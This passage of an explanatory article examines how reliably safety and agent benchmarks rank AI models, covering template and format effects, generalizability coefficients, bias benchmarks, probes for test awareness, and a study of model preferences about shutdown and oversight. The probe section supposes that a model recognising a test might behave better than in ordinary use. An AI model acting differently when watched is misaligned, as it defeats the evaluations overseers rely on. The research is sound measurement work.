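Changing the question format can reorder models only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. On sycophancy, moving from multiple choice to open-ended answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus's by 32.9, so GPT-5.2 ranked first in multiple choice and Opus in open-ended answers. DeepSeek and Mistral also traded places, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.6. The scores in the two formats correlate at about 0.71 across the five models. If we treat the formats as two randomly chosen templates, this correlation is a rough estimate of the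 coefficient for a single format on these questions.

On BBQ, every model gave at least 97.5% safe answers in the open-ended format (at most three failures in 120 replies), so there was almost no difference to rank them by.

### What five models can establish

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient with set-ups and benchmarks in place of items and templates. It estimates how well a model's average safety score would keep its position with other set-ups and benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others accounted for 58.8% of the variance. Gringras projects that eight set-ups and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Because the four benchmarks measure different things, a low coefficient is not evidence against a ranking on any single benchmark.

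The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Even if a tester knew five models' long-run scores exactly, they could estimate the spread among models in general only roughly. If scores follow a bell curve, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. The correlation of 0.71 between answer formats is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.98. Narrowing these intervals requires testing more models, since adding questions would hardly help.

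In February 2026, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.00, with an interval from 0 to 0.75, in the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The data then included 2,000 sycophancy results labelled Gemini 3 Pro that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6% of the older model's direct answers were non-sycophantic, the lowest share of any model, while Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers about 90% of the time on the other benchmarks. This mismatch probably made the benchmarks seem to disagree more than they do. Excluding those results and 66 faulty ones from GPT-5.2 left a gap in the data, so Gringras dropped Gemini from the calculation and got 0.25. A method that tolerates the gap gives 0.37 with all six models, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58. The estimate changes too much with a single model or benchmark to settle whether an average safety score is useful.

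Other figures have changed since February. The effect of answer format on BBQ was 16.2 points in the post and is 4.8 points in the October 2026 version.

Five models are enough to prove that reversals happen, since Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on the same 500 questions. But five are too few to establish how common reversals are. The results also don't show that average safety scores are worthless, because the interval includes values that would be good enough for many decisions.

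### When more tasks help

Tests of what agents can do provide data on many more models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 results from nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming and similar work. The results covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The paper used the formula above with tasks as the items and scaffolds as the templates.

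The coefficient ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks for ranking models, but it was never below 0.93 for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold. The invented case shows the same contrast, with 0.46 for models and 0.91 for combinations. Someone buying a finished product can treat a good match between model and scaffold as part of its quality, but someone choosing a model to put in a different scaffold has to treat it as error.

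With unlimited tasks, the coefficient for models would have risen by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which already had 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone could raise the coefficient above 0.75 on only two benchmarks, one of which, CORE-Bench Hard, had just 45 tasks.

To see whether more items are worth buying, a tester can compare the current coefficient with its ceiling for unlimited items:

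ceiling = V_model / (V_model + V_model-by-template/n_t)

With 20 items in one template, the invented test has a coefficient of 0.17 and a ceiling of 0.50, so more items would help a great deal. At 400 items the coefficient is 0.46, already close to that ceiling, so the money is better spent on more templates.

The ceilings Hardy's team calculated are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two scaffolds was 0.15, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58, so the real ceiling there could be much higher than 0.153.

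To rank models across many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,100, while running everything cost more than $47,000. They also checked their estimates of the models' abilities against four benchmarks they had not used. The average tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the nine benchmark scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

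### Bias benchmarks in many set-ups

Two studies from May 2026 varied the set-up of bias and safety benchmarks far more widely than Gringras did, but neither calculated a coefficient. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks. On four of these, it used 48 set-ups that differed in the template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On XSTest, the set-ups produced all six possible rankings of the three models. On TruthfulQA, 48% of the set-ups disagreed with the majority about which of two models ranked higher. Yet in each of the four TruthfulQA set-ups checked, the ranking stayed the same across three random samples of 80% of the items.

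A large V_model-by-template would produce this pattern of stable results across items and unstable ones across set-ups. The evidence for stability is weak, though, because samples of 80% of the items overlap heavily. The count of six orders on XSTest also overstates how much the rankings varied, since an order counts even if it appears in only one of the 48 set-ups. No pair of models went against its majority order in more than 29% of the set-ups.

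Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark of whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. They presented the answer options in 11 ways and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, then ran each of the 22 resulting formats five times. For a typical model and category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variance in the score, depending on the measure.

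These percentages are not comparable with the shares in a generalizability analysis. The questions stayed the same throughout, so the only competing source of variance was the difference between repeated runs. Chance alone would give the format a share of about 19%. The percentages also include shifts that affected every model equally, which would not change a ranking.

The rankings Tang's team plotted are more direct evidence. In the four categories shown, models often moved between the top and the bottom when the format changed. Some of this movement may have occurred because the models' scores were close to begin with. On BBQ's questions about physical appearance, for example, the bias score of GLM 4.7 Flash ranged from −0.002 to 0.122 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang's team describes this as a 57-fold difference, but the ratio is so large only because the smaller score is almost zero.

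### Prompts that decide what a probe finds

The most extreme case comes from attempts to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that does might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers look for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They subtract the average activations over ordinary prompts from the average over prompts that announce a test. The result is a direction called a probe, and the model's score is how well the probe separates other test prompts from ordinary ones.

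Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks the same and changed only the text around them. Each of the 36 versions of this text, or wrappers, paired one of six ways of announcing a test with one of six ways of suggesting ordinary use. The main analysis covered four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. The variance from model-by-wrapper effects was 13.4 times that from model-by-item effects. With unlimited wrappers, the remaining error comes from the items, so raising the coefficient above 0.54 would take more items.

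The choice of wrapper could determine a study's conclusion. Scores rose with model size for 21 of the 36 wrappers and fell for the other 15. Two earlier studies had found opposite trends, and both results lie within the range Noël found.

The coefficient is low partly because the four models hardly differed. Their average scores across all wrappers spanned only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Noël repeated the experiment with two other model families, and the coefficients across all three ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. All are far below 0.80, but with so few models in each family, the exact values mean little.

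### Templates that are too alike

The formula assumes that each template is an independent draw from all the templates a tester might have used. Noël's 36 wrappers aren't independent, because each shares its test framing with five others and its ordinary framing with another five. Treating them as independent gives the full experiment a coefficient of 0.63, which fell to 0.26 when Noël accounted for the shared framings.

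Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a related problem in measuring what models prefer. The study examines how each model ranks 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or remaining under human oversight, rather than how the models rank against each other. Hung asked eight models about every outcome with five instruments (different prompt formats for eliciting a preference) and repeated everything five times. Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers the other five.

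The coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.05 with one instrument used once, and 0.35 with all five instruments and five repeats. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

Hung also compared the models on each outcome separately, which is closer to a safety ranking. For willingness to accept human oversight, the coefficient was 0.89 with five instruments, so the models' relative scores should stay similar if the instruments change. For four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated variance between models was zero.

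Some of the five instruments were nearly duplicates. Asking a model to choose between two outcomes and asking it to predict its own choice gave average rankings that correlated at 0.99. Two instruments that raised the stakes step by step correlated at 0.86. But the direct choice and one of the stepwise instruments correlated at −0.29. The five are therefore closer to three distinct instruments. The projection of 38 assumes that new instruments would be as varied as the existing ones.

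A safety tester who writes ten slight variations of one template would have the same problem. The models would rank almost identically on all ten, so V_model-by-template would be close to zero and the coefficient would look excellent. But switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers could still reverse the ranking.
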